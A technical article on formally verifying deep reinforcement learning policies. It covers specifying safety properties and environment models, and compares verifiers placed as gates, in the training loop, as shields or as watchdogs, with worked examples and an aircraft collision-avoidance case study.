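# Safety verification for deep reinforcement learning policies: where the verifier sits and what it can guarantee

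## Deep reinforcement learning policies and what it means to verify one

In reinforcement learning, a program learns how to act by trial and error. It receives a numerical score for what it does, rather than being shown the correct action for each situation, and a learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour to raise that score. In deep reinforcement learning, the algorithm adjusts a neural network that takes in a description of the situation and outputs an action. The trained network is the program's *policy*. Researchers have used such policies to control robots, drive cars, play games and propose medical treatments. Verifying a policy means proving mathematically that it meets a stated requirement in every situation the requirement covers, or finding a situation in which it fails.

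### Agent, environment and policy

The decision-maker is the agent, and whatever it acts on is the environment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes their interaction as a loop. At each time step, the environment presents a state, the agent selects an action according to its policy, and the environment responds with a reward (a single number) and a new state. One run from a starting state to an end is an episode.

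A state describes everything relevant about the environment at one moment. An observation is the information the agent's sensors deliver, which may be incomplete. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes the two and notes that a common simplification is to assume the observation reveals the whole state. The assumption matters for safety. A camera that cannot see round a corner delivers the same image whether or not someone is standing there, and a policy that relies on that image alone has to treat the two cases alike.

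The standard formal model of this setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a function P(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent's return is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. The goal of learning is to find a policy that maximizes the expected return.

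In a small problem, the agent can keep a table with an entry for every state and action. Larger problems have too many states for a table. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* (Landers and Doryab, 2023) puts the number of states in computer Go at about 10¹⁷⁰, and a robot whose position can take any value has infinitely many. A neural network replaces the table with a formula that also covers states the agent has never encountered. The network is a series of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. Some policy networks output a command directly, such as a steering angle. Others output a score for each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest score.

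During training, the algorithm runs many episodes, usually in simulation, trying actions partly at random and adjusting the weights to raise the return. Engineers normally freeze the weights at deployment. The policy is then a fixed mathematical function, and a proof about it holds until someone changes the function.

### Why a high average return leaves rare failures

Training maximises an average. For a policy π and a starting state s₀, and leaving the discount aside, Murphy writes the quantity as

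V(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ],

where E stands for the expected value over everything random in the episode. An event that almost never happens hardly moves this number. Suppose that a crash costs 1,000 points, and that a bolder style of driving earns one extra point per episode but causes a crash once in 100,000 episodes. The crashes cost 0.01 points per episode on average and the boldness earns 1, so the optimum is to drive boldly. Only a penalty above 100,000 points would reverse the preference, and even then the training run would have to stumble on the crash before the algorithm could learn anything from it.

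Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, measured how rare such failures can be. They trained a simulated humanoid over 300,000 episodes, rewarding it for standing upright. The finished agent still fell about once in every 110,000 episodes, so a test of 1,000 episodes would have had less than a 1% chance of including a fall. König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, found even rarer failures in CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart. A decision-tree policy with a near-maximal average return failed from just 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. The reward in CartPole already covers the safety requirement completely, since the agent earns a point for each step until the pole falls or the cart leaves its track. But because the maximum return is 500, those 12 failures can lower the average by at most 0.00006 points.

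Writing safety into the reward therefore helps but does not guarantee safe behaviour. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) lists further ways it can fail. A hand-written reward may omit a detail, and the agent then learns to collect the reward unsafely. Rewards learned from human feedback deal poorly with constraints that rarely apply. Even a correct reward does not determine how the policy behaves in states unlike those seen in training.

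That last difficulty is worse for a policy than for most neural networks, because a policy influences which states it encounters. An image classifier's output doesn't affect the next image it receives, but a driving policy that steers slightly too far left must then act from a position slightly too far left. Perhaps training seldom produced that position, and the policy's next error there may be larger. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, point out that a policy can pass a robustness check at every step and still end in an unsafe state, because errors compound over a long run. A list of typical inputs is therefore a poor basis for a safety claim about a policy, since the relevant inputs are the ones that the policy and its environment generate together.

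### The robot and the wall

A small example, simple enough to work through by hand, shows what a verifier has to deal with. A robot stands d metres from a wall. At each step its policy reads d exactly and commands a move of u metres towards the wall, where u may be anything from −0.2 (backing away by 20 centimetres) to 1. The robot also drifts by an amount w that the policy neither chooses nor knows in advance. After the step the distance is

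d′ = d − u + w, with w between −0.1 and 0.1.

A positive w moves the robot away from the wall, and a negative w moves it closer. The drift is a *disturbance*, an effect on the system that the policy does not control and that engineers usually assume stays within stated bounds. The equation and the bounds form the *environment model*, which a verifier relies on to describe how the world responds to actions. This model gives only the range of w, not the probability of each value as a Markov decision process would, so a proof has to cover every drift in the range, however unlikely. The *safety property*, a precise statement of what must always hold or never happen, is that d stays at or above 0.

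The policy is a very small neural network built from the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(x) = max(x, 0). The trained network computes

u = ReLU(d) − ReLU(d − 1).

The network has one input, two hidden units and one output. The first hidden unit computes ReLU(d), and the second, with a bias of −1, computes ReLU(d − 1). The output is the first minus the second. At a distance of 3 metres that gives 3 − 2 = 1, and at 0.4 metres it gives 0.4 − 0 = 0.4. For every d at or above 0, the output is min(d, 1). The robot advances a full metre while it has at least a metre to go, and after that commands exactly the remaining distance. A reward for reaching the wall quickly could well produce such a policy.

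One can read the behaviour off the formula here, but not for networks in use. A standard set of test problems concerns ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers. Each unit can be in its flat or rising part, so every added unit can double the number of combinations a verifier might have to consider.

### What a verifier can answer

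A *verifier* is the module that decides whether a safety property holds. The simplest such property, which the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) uses throughout, is that a network f maps every input in a set X to an output in a set Y of acceptable outputs. For the robot, this could mean that the commanded move stays within its permitted range for every distance from 0 to 10 metres. Checking whether the robot ever passes the wall also requires the equation of motion.

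A verifier may prove the property, find a *counterexample* (a concrete input, state or run that violates the property), or return "unknown" because it ran out of time or memory or because its method was too coarse to decide. Many tools encode the violation rather than the property and search for an input that satisfies it. For these tools, "unsatisfiable" means that no such input exists, so the property holds.

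A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on the input and looking at the output. A claim of safety has no equally simple check, so the reader has to trust the verifier. Two properties of the verifier are therefore important. It is *sound* if it never declares something unsafe to be safe, and *complete* if, given enough time, it always reaches a definite answer. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound. Completeness is harder because the worst-case amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of ReLU units.

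Definitions of a sound verifier differ on whether it may report a violation where there is none. The definition of Liu and colleagues allows this, and only completeness rules it out. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) uses a stricter definition, which also requires a sound verifier to produce only genuine counterexamples. Anyone who gets an "unsafe" result should therefore check whether the tool also provides a concrete failing case.

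False alarms arise from *over-approximation*. A verifier can cover infinitely many inputs by passing a whole set of them through the network's layers at once, as *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains, to obtain a set of outputs. Computing that set exactly is often too slow, so the verifier computes a larger set of simple shape, such as an interval, that contains every possible output and perhaps some impossible ones. If the true outputs run from 0 to 0.8, the verifier's interval runs from 0 to 1.1, and the limit is 1, the property holds, but the verifier cannot confirm it because its interval crosses the limit. When the larger set does stay within the limit, the true outputs must too, so the proof is valid. König and colleagues report the same asymmetry in their own tool, where a "safe" result is always a proof but an "unsafe" result may be inaccurate.

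Even if a verification algorithm is sound, the program that implements it may have bugs and give wrong answers. A public competition has compared these programs every year since 2020. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that a tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, nothing for "unknown", and minus 150 for a wrong answer. One wrong answer therefore cancels fifteen correct ones, which is roughly the right penalty for a false assurance of safety. Eight of the thirteen tools in 2026 gave at least one answer on the main set of problems that was wrong or lacked its counterexample. The winner gave one such answer and solved 3,164 problems.

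Testing runs the policy from chosen or random starting points and can expose a failure, but the input space is effectively infinite, so any number of clean runs leaves most of it untested. A better search makes finding a failure more likely. Uesato and colleagues trained a second network on the failures of earlier, weaker versions of their humanoid to predict which starting positions were dangerous. With its help they needed a median of 33 episodes to find a fall, whereas random testing needed 110,000. But a failure may still exist even if such a search finds none, and a tester can offer at most a statistical bound on how often failures occur. A sound proof excludes failure throughout the set it covers, but it applies to a model of the floor and motors, while a test on a physical robot involves the real ones. If the drift can reach 0.3 metres, a theorem about drifts of up to 0.1 metres does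 not guarantee safety.

### Origins of the field

The verification of learned policies draws on three lines of work. Researchers have discussed risk in reinforcement learning since at least the 1990s; Krasowski and colleagues trace the discussion to a 1994 paper by Heger. They credit García and Fernández with the field's first classification, in 2015, which separates methods that change what the agent optimises from methods that change how it explores. Neural network verification developed separately, from formal methods for ordinary software. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a solver for networks of ReLU units, and showed that the underlying problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. The third line, run-time enforcement, leaves the policy unchanged and supervises its actions during operation. Alshiekh and colleagues brought it to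 reinforcement learning in 2018 as shielding, in which an added component restricts or overrides the policy's choice of actions. The three lines have not fully merged. Marzari and colleagues still describe the literature as fragmented, with methods that rest on different assumptions and aim at different notions of correctness, so two policies both called "verified" may have very different guarantees.

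## Stating the safety property and the environment model

A safety requirement such as "don't hit the wall" must be written as a formula before a verifier can check it. If the harm develops over several steps, the verifier also needs a model of how the environment responds to actions. Two engineers can write different formulas and models for the same requirement and get opposite results for the same network.

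### Properties of a single decision

An input-output property concerns the network alone. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write it as

for every input x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)),

where f is the network, the precondition P picks out the inputs of interest, and the postcondition Q states what the output must satisfy. In Property 3 of the ACAS Xu test set, P selects the situations in which another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, and Q rules out the advice "clear of conflict". For a policy, P is typically a small region around one situation, which allows for noise in the sensors.

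For the robot, "never command more than 1 metre" becomes

0 ≤ d ≤ 10 ⇒ u ≤ 1.

Over this range the trained network outputs min(d, 1), which is never more than 1, so the property holds. The proof uses neither the drift nor the equation of motion, so it doesn't show where the robot ends up.

### The query describes the violation

To use a tool that searches for violations, the engineer negates the property and asks for an x with P(x) and not Q(f(x)). For the robot, that is a distance between 0 and 10 at which the command exceeds 1. In version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, the standard query language for these tools, the body of the query is:

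```
(declare-network policy
  (declare-input D real [1])
  (declare-output U real [1]))
(assert (>= D[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= D[0] 10.0))
(assert (> U[0] 1.0))
```

The query is unsatisfiable if no value of D makes all three assertions true. According to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), the word "real" lets the solver treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, with the acknowledged risk that the answer is unsound because the deployed program computes with rounded ones.

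From here on, a query describes a violation of the safety property, so "unsatisfiable" means safe. The annual competition and *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) both use this convention. In the paper's toy example, the property is that a network's output always exceeds 5, so the query is for an input with an output of at most 5. The input (0, −1) gives 0, so the query is satisfiable and the property fails.

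Other papers use the same words the other way round. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, write "SAT" for a policy that always satisfies its specification and "UNSAT" for one with a counterexample. The meaning of Y also varies. Marzari and colleagues define Y as the set of unsafe outputs, though in their worked example the formula for Y describes the safe ones. In *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025), Y is the set of allowed outputs. The safety test is therefore that all the network's outputs lie inside Y if Y is the safe set, and that none do if Y is the unsafe set.

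Cordeiro and colleagues list manual negation among the weaknesses of the original query language, and it is easy to get wrong. Suppose a policy scores three actions and must choose "left". The property is that left outscores forward *and* left outscores right. Its negation is that forward scores at least as high as left *or* right does. If an engineer keeps the "and", the solver searches only for inputs where both other actions score at least as high as left, and it can return "unsatisfiable" for a policy that regularly drives forward. Contradictory input bounds are worse because they make every property come out as proved. For example, no input satisfies both D ≥ 10 and D ≤ 0. An easy precaution is to delete the assertion about the output and confirm that the solver then finds an input.

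### Properties of whole runs

"Never reach d below 0" concerns the positions the robot passes through. It is an *invariance* property, one that forbids the system ever to leave a safe set. König and colleagues write it, for a set of starting states S₀ and a limit of n steps, as

for all s₀ in S₀ and all t ≤ n: s_t is in S_safe.

With a disturbance in the model, the statement must also hold for every sequence of disturbances. The violation query for the robot is therefore satisfied by a starting distance between 0 and 10, a drift between −0.1 and 0.1 at each step, and a step t at which d_t < 0, with the equation of motion linking each distance to the next. The network meets the first property but violates this one, and a single step is enough to show it. From d = 1 the network commands u = 1, and with a drift of −0.1 the robot ends at 1 − 1 − 0.1 = −0.1, ten centimetres past the wall. The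 same drift causes a collision from any distance below 1.1 metres, and the policy brings the robot within that distance from every starting point.

The formula for reaching a goal by a deadline is almost the same, with "for some t ≤ n" in place of "for all t ≤ n" and a goal set in place of the safe set. König and colleagues verify a property of this kind for MountainCar, where a car must get to the top of a hill within 200 steps. The robot also meets such a goal, since it gets to d ≤ 0.1 within 11 steps from any start at 10 metres or less. In the worst case, drift shortens each step by 0.1 metres, so the robot is at 1 metre after ten steps and at 0.1 after eleven. That proof is valid even though the same policy can drive through the wall. A policy that backs away by 20 centimetres at every step keeps d above 0 forever but never reaches the goal, so engineers usually need both kinds of property.

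Without a deadline, "the robot eventually arrives" is a *liveness* property. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) distinguishes safety from liveness properties by their counterexamples. A finite run that ends in a bad state refutes a safety property, but only an infinite run that never reaches the good state refutes a liveness property. If the robot must arrive within n steps, the first n steps of a run are enough to show whether it did.

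Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses requirements on the order of events. It builds them from conditions on single states: □φ means that φ holds at every step, ◇φ that it holds at some step, and φ U ψ that ψ holds at some step and φ at every step before it. The robot's safety property is □(d ≥ 0), and its violation is ◇(d < 0). Now suppose the robot must sound a horn before it comes within a metre of the wall. The violation is

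¬horn U (d < 1 ∧ ¬horn),

a run with no horn up to and including a step at which d is below 1. The current distance does not reveal whether this has happened, so the verifier needs a memory. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, use a standard construction for this. They pair each state of the environment with a state of a small automaton, which for the horn would have three states: silent so far, horn sounded, rule broken. The property then becomes an invariance again, "never reach *rule broken*". The construction works for any property whose violations all begin with a recognisable *bad prefix*, a finite stretch of a run that no continuation can put right, provided a finite automaton can detect those prefixes. The cost is size, since the combined system can be exponentially larger than the original, as Marzari and colleagues warn.

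Some systems cannot guarantee that they will never reach an unsafe state, so the engineer can instead limit the probability of reaching one. In probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), P<0.1(◇ unsafe) means that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is below 0.1. Checking this property requires a model of the environment as a Markov decision process. Fixing the policy turns that process into a Markov chain, because only chance then decides what happens next. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes how the tool COOL-MC builds the chain. Starting from the initial state, the tool queries the policy for an action in every state it reaches and adds only the states that action can lead to. The model checker Storm then computes the probability. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement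 Learning Policies*, do the same for policies that choose their actions partly at random.

Suppose the robot starts at 1 metre and the drift is −0.1 with probability 0.01, 0 with probability 0.98, and 0.1 with probability 0.01. After one step, the robot's position equals the drift. From 0 or 0.1, the policy again commands exactly the remaining distance, so the next position equals the next drift. Each step therefore has a 1% chance of taking the robot past the wall, and the risk within n steps is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This risk is 9.6% for ten steps and 10.5% for eleven, and it approaches 1 as n grows. The policy satisfies a failure probability limit of 0.1 over ten steps but violates it when there is no horizon, so a probability of failure means little without the number of steps.

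### Choosing the environment model

The model determines which of these properties a verifier can check at all.

| Environment model | What it supplies | Properties it can support |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only the network | Input-output properties |
| Exact deterministic | One next state for each state and action | Invariance, reaching a goal, LTL |
| Deterministic with bounded disturbance | A set of possible next states | The same, for every disturbance within the bounds, but no probabilities |
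| Markov decision process | A probability for each next state | PCTL; also "never", if the verifier counts every outcome of non-zero probability as possible |
| Game against an adversary | The moves open to an opponent, sometimes with chance as well | Worst-case forms of the properties above, including probability bounds where the game contains chance |
| Learned | An estimate of one of these models from data | The same as the model it estimates, subject to the error of the estimate |

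The verdict on "never reach d below 0" changes with the environment model in each row. Without a model, nobody can pose the question. With an exact model that leaves out the drift, the next distance is d − min(d, 1), which is never negative, so the policy is provably safe forever. Adding bounded drift to the model makes the policy unsafe, and if the model assigns probabilities to the drift, the verdict becomes a percentage.

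Bounds suit disturbances that have a physical limit. Krasowski and colleagues recommend probabilistic methods where no such limit is available. Errors that follow a bell-shaped distribution, for example, have no largest value, so the claim that an unsafe event never happens is false for almost any system. A game suits environments with other decision-makers, such as a pedestrian whose habits nobody has measured. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, build such a game by replacing chance events in a Markov decision process with an adversary's choices. The resulting guarantee covers any pedestrian move that the model includes. Bounded drift is also a simple game, in which the opponent picks w.

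A learned model weakens the guarantee. Goodall and Belardinelli's method has three modes with different guarantees. If the engineer knows the transition probabilities exactly, the method guarantees the chosen level of safety from the first training step. If the method has to estimate them from data, the guarantee becomes statistical. If it learns no model and estimates the risk of each action directly, there is only a proof that the estimates converge. Model errors also accumulate over a run. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a bound on the reward lost to the safety mechanism contains a term Tη, where η measures the mismatch between the learned model and the true one and T is a number of steps.

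Sometimes the engineer has only a simulator, and its equations are unavailable or too complex to approximate. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) uses sampling in that case. Sampled runs give upper and lower bounds, valid with a stated confidence, on how often the policy violates the property. The bounds are less informative the further apart they are.

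### Abstraction, and the step from observations to model states

A model can leave out anything that doesn't affect the property. For a property about the wall, it needs distance and drift but not the colour of the floor. Pranger and Könighofer call the reduced model a safety-critical abstraction and connect it to the running system with a translation function that maps each observation to a state of the model. The function copies the agent's coordinates if the model uses them, and rounds them if the model is coarser.

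Rounding can make a proof invalid. Suppose the robot's model divides distance to the wall into cells half a metre wide, and the engineer works out the transitions from the middle of each cell. From 1.25 metres the robot moves to somewhere between 0.15 and 0.35, so the cell from 1 to 1.5 looks safe. But that cell also contains 1 metre, from which the robot can hit the wall. A sound abstraction has to include every outcome from every point in the cell, which here means the whole range from −0.1 to 0.6. This causes false alarms, since the model now allows a collision in one step from 1.4 metres, which the real robot cannot have. Krasowski and colleagues call a model *conformant* if it over-approximates the real system's uncertainties in this way and covers everything relevant to safety. Checking whether a given model is conformant requires measurements on the real machine.

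A similar gap, which Cordeiro and colleagues call the *embedding gap*, separates the quantities in the property from the numbers that enter the network. A yes-or-no switch may enter the network as 0 or 1, but engineers usually let the verifier search the whole range between them to save computation. A counterexample at 0.97 then corresponds to no position of the switch. Errors in units are harder to notice. If the robot's network took distances in centimetres, the query above would cover only the last 10 centimetres before the wall, and an "unsatisfiable" result would leave the other 9.9 metres unchecked.

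### Specifications that prove too little

A proof covers only the hazards in the formula. In CartPole, a policy that keeps the pole upright by driving the cart off the end of its track would satisfy a property that limits only the pole's angle. For the robot, d ≥ 0 rules out only collisions with the wall in front, so a policy that always backs away would satisfy it even if the robot reversed into another obstacle.

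Engineers also weaken specifications on purpose. No policy can prevent every collision, because another driver can run into a stationary car. Krasowski and colleagues report that practical specifications often retreat to *legal* or *passive* safety, which do not count unavoidable violations caused by other agents against the policy. Legal safety for a car typically means

□(others obey the traffic rules) ⇒ □(no collision),

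and passive safety for a robot means □(collision ⇒ the robot is at rest). Both are reasonable standards of conduct for a machine, and often the strongest that anyone can prove. They are not promises that nobody gets hurt. If a pedestrian steps into the road against the lights, the left side of the first formula is false and the car satisfies the specification whatever it does next. An engineer who wants the car to brake anyway has to add that as a separate property.

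A third error is to state the property over what the policy observes when the danger depends on the true state. Amir and colleagues verify Aurora, a neural network that sets how fast a computer sends data over the Internet. The states of their model are Aurora's inputs, which are statistics on recent packet loss and delay. One of their properties is that Aurora does not slow down when those statistics are excellent. This is a sensible requirement for Aurora's decision, but it does not establish that the connection is free of congestion, since the statistics describe the recent past.

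Suppose the robot's sensor can be wrong by up to 0.05 metres either way. Even if a proof shows that the *reading* never falls below 0, the robot could be 0.05 metres past the wall. The property should therefore use the true distance d, while the policy receives d + e, with the sensor error e treated as a second disturbance. With this change, the policy is unsafe even in the drift-free model, where it was previously judged safe. At a true distance of 0.9 metres, the sensor can read 0.95, so the robot advances 0.95 metres and hits the wall.

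## Choosing where the verifier sits

After specifying the safety property and the environment model, the engineer has to decide what the verifier will check. It can check the network itself, either the successive weights that the learning algorithm produces during training or the final weights that go into the deployed system. Or it can sit between the policy and the environment, where observations come in from the sensors and actions go out to the motors, often many times a second. There it checks individual situations and actions, regardless of which network chose the actions.

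### Four positions

A *gate* is a verifier that runs once, between training and deployment. It takes the finished network and the property, and returns a proof, a counterexample or "unknown". Marzari and colleagues also describe methods that map the whole region of inputs in which the policy fails. In the example of the robot and the wall, a gate that also has the equation of motion could return the single collision from 1 metre, or the whole range of dangerous distances below 1.1 metres. The engineer then knows that the policy is unsafe but still needs a better one.

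A verifier inside the *training loop* sends its result back to the learning algorithm. König and colleagues' tool runs the verifier between rounds of training, then starts many of the next round's episodes in the regions that led to a violation. *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) runs its verifier at every training step. The verifier computes the range of outputs the network could produce, and the distance between that range and the permitted one becomes part of the reward. For the robot, either kind of loop might produce the policy u = min(d − 0.1, 1). This policy stops 10 centimetres short of the wall, so the worst drift only just brings the robot into contact.

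A *shield* sits between the policy and the environment and checks each proposed action against the current state. For the robot, the worst next distance is d − u − 0.1, so the shield accepts any u up to d − 0.1 and lowers larger commands to that value. At 1 metre, the original policy commands a full metre and the shield reduces it to 0.9. A safe action must also be available at every later step, so Krasowski and colleagues define an action as safe only if every state it can lead to offers another safe action. The robot always has one, because even at d = 0 it can back away by 10 centimetres.

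A *watchdog* runs alongside the policy and can issue a command to switch to a backup controller, rather than a corrected action. The backup controller then follows its own plan until the danger passes. Watchdogs overlap with shields, since a shield that replaces every rejected action with the output of a fixed backup controller works in much the same way.

| | Gate | Training loop | Shield | Watchdog and backup |
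|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receives | Final network and property | Each candidate network and the property | Current state and proposed action | Current state, often also the policy's current action |
| Runs | Once, and again after any retraining | Between rounds or at every training step | At every control step, in training, deployment or both | At every control step, in training, deployment or both |
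| Returns | Verdict, counterexample or unsafe region | The same, or a distance from the property | The action, a corrected action or a list of permitted ones | Command to switch to the backup or back to the policy |
| Needs to know | Weights; also an environment model if the property concerns whole runs | As for the gate | Environment model, but not the weights | Environment model and the backup's behaviour, but not the weights |
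| Time budget | Hours or days | Short enough to repeat many times | Less than one control step | Less than one control step, with time left for the backup to act |
| Parts to trust | Verifier, property, model, and the match between verified and deployed network | As for the gate, but only at the final check | Shield, property, model, sensors, timing and the link to the motors | As for the shield, plus the switch and the backup |

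### Analysing the network or checking its actions

A gate has to analyse the network, and the computation this takes grows with the size of the network. Properties of whole runs take even more computation because, as Amir and colleagues explain, checking several decisions in a row is like checking one much larger network. The time needed also depends on whether the answer must be exact. On VCAS, a collision-avoidance benchmark, Marzari and colleagues report that an exact map of the unsafe inputs took an hour and 46 minutes, while a method that gives up exactness for a statistical guarantee covered 90% of the region in under a second. But all of this computation happens before deployment, and afterwards the policy runs at full speed with nothing attached to it.

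Moving the verifier into the training loop multiplies the computation needed for verification by the number of checks. König and colleagues allow up to 11 rounds of fine-tuning on CartPole, and they stop early if the verifier gets further on a new candidate than it did on the current policy but then runs out of memory. Yang and colleagues can check at every step because each check passes intervals through the network only once, which is fast but coarse.

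A shield can treat the network as a black box, so the test u ≤ d − 0.1 takes one subtraction and one comparison whether the policy has two hidden units or two billion. The shield also has to consider only the robot's current state, whereas the gate has to cover every distance from 0 to 10 metres. But the shield needs an environment model and computation at every step, and systems with more state variables than the robot need far more than one comparison. Krasowski and colleagues note that engineers can work out the safe actions in advance when states and actions are discrete, but that this is often infeasible with continuous states, so the calculation has to happen during operation.

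Some of that work can still move offline. Mitsch's *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* uses the ModelPlex method, which turns a proof about a model into a formula that a computer can evaluate from sensor readings with little computation. The computationally demanding reasoning happens once, and the running system only evaluates the formula.

A gate's proof covers only the weights that were verified, so a policy that keeps learning in service would need a new proof after each update. A shield avoids this because its guarantee does not depend on the weights.

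Only a shield or a watchdog can protect exploration during training. A verifier in the training loop checks the network's weights, and by the time it finds a fault, the robot may already have carried out that round's actions. Even a network that has just passed the check gives no protection while it is still exploring, because the learning algorithm adds random deviations to its output and the proof covers only the output without them. This matters a great deal on a physical machine, though not in a simulator, and waiting for the policy to improve does not solve the problem. In Krasowski and colleagues' experiments on a simulated pendulum and quadrotor, the learners without a shield still committed violations after training had converged, while the shielded learners committed none at any stage.

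### Which parts need to be trusted

None of the four positions requires trusting the learning algorithm. A gate does require trusting the verifier's code, the property, the model, and that the deployed network is the one that passed. Mitsch points out that closed-loop verification tools contain a lot of code in which a bug could invalidate the result, and that their over-approximations in practice limit guarantees to a few seconds of operation. Mitsch proposes using a theorem prover to show that any controller obeying certain rules is safe for unlimited time, so that the network verifier only has to check whether the network obeys those rules.

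In a training loop, the verifier's intermediate verdicts can be less reliable than its final one. If it wrongly reports a fault in round three, the algorithm wastes some training on a harmless region. If it misses a fault, the next round may catch it, but a fault missed in the final check puts an unsafe policy into service.

With a shield, the safety proof no longer depends on the policy being correct, but the sensors join the list of trusted parts. The calculation d − u − 0.1 can't be relied on if d is wrong. Krasowski and colleagues therefore require that the perception system deliver observations within known error bounds, and that someone verify this as well. If the shield gets the distance to the nearest person from a camera and a second neural network, the engineer has only replaced the policy with a vision network on the list of trusted parts, and that network may be harder to verify.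 A simple range sensor that serves only the shield is often a better choice. The shield's timing must also be trusted, because a correct verdict is useless if it arrives after the motors have moved.

A watchdog depends on all of this and on its backup controller, which may sit idle for months and then has to work on the first attempt.

### From watchdog to verified network at the Applied Physics Laboratory

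The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) in the US has worked on both kinds of verifier for aircraft, starting with a watchdog for ACAS X, the Federal Aviation Administration's next-generation collision avoidance system. Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues built the watchdog in *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*. ACAS X advises pilots to climb or descend, mostly from a precomputed table rather than a neural network, but the watchdog treats ACAS X as a black box and would work the same way with a learned policy.

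The watchdog divides all situations into four regions. In the *safeable* region, the primary controller can take any action for one more step, because a safe manoeuvre will still be available afterwards. In the *critical* region, a safe manoeuvre exists but has to start now. In the *unsafe* region, no manoeuvre guarantees safety, and in the *fail* region, a collision has happened or is certain. The watchdog does not intervene in the safeable region. In the critical region, it takes over unless the primary controller's action belongs to a safe plan. For the robot at the wall, distances of 1.1 metres or more are safeable, and shorter distances, down to 0, are critical.

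The team tested the safety controller on encounters in which ACAS X had given advice that allowed a near mid-air collision although safe advice existed. When the sensor noise stayed within the limits that the proofs assumed, the safety controller prevented all of these near collisions. The team then added noise beyond those limits, where the guarantee no longer held. ACAS X alone had a near collision in about 90% of these encounters. Feeding the safety controller's ratings into ACAS X's scoring of possible advice reduced this to about 45%. In 500,000 encounters typical of US airspace, using the ratings in this way lowered the probability of a near collision only from 1.69 to 1.63 in 10,000, since ordinary traffic rarely gets into the critical region.

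*Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, 2021) gives a different motive for the laboratory's next project. The team recognized that a primary controller and a fallback might interfere with each other and hold up progress towards the goal. The article presents this as a risk of the design and describes no case of it happening.

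A watchdog that receives only the wall robot's distance d from the wall, and not the policy's command, can keep the robot safe but prevent it from finishing its task. The policy may command an advance of up to a metre and drift may add 0.1, so the watchdog has to switch to the backup whenever d is below 1.1. Suppose the backup retreats by 0.2 metres per step and, for simplicity, no drift occurs. The robot starts at 10 metres and drives to 1, where the backup takes over and retreats to 1.2. The policy regains control and advances to 0.2. The backup then needs five steps to get back to 1.2, and the cycle repeats forever. Although both controllers work as designed and the robot never hits the wall, it never gets within 0.1 metres of it, as its task requires.

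A policy that is safe by itself would not need the interruptions. In 2020 the project, called Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning, set out to prove directly that a policy was safe. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues trained a small network, with two hidden layers of 16 units, on a simplified encounter in which two aircraft fly towards each other at constant horizontal speed. The intruder changes its vertical acceleration to try to hit the other aircraft, and the network controlling that aircraft has to avoid the intruder with as little change of altitude as possible.

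The earlier division into regions also reduced what had to be proved. The network's choice cannot do irreparable harm in a safeable situation, so a proof needs to cover only critical situations. The team divided the space of situations into 23.2 million small cubes, of which about 185,000 (0.8%) were critical. For each of these, a solver had to show that the network's acceleration stayed within safe bounds.

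Verification succeeded for only 21,400 cubes, about 12%, and found a counterexample in more than 90% of the others. Some of these counterexamples may be false alarms, because the team calculated the safe bounds conservatively and assumed the most hostile intruder possible. Still, verification usually failed to prove the ordinarily trained network safe in the situations where its choice mattered. Only 9.9% of randomly sampled encounters ever entered a critical cube. That figure measures how often the network faces a decisive choice, not how often it crashes, and it depends on how the team sampled the encounters.

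The project therefore demonstrated an efficient way to check a network but did not produce one that passed. The team also found a way to adjust a network's weights with a solver so that the network gives the required outputs on a finite set of examples. APL continued to work on watchdogs too, and the 2021 article describes a verified one, from a project for the Air Force Research Laboratory, that keeps experimental aircraft inside their test range. With results like these, a designer would have good reason to combine the gate and the watchdog, using the gate to find the critical cubes where the network is sound and the watchdog to cover the rest.

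### A selection procedure

Five questions settle most cases. They are in this order because an early answer can rule out positions that later answers would favour.

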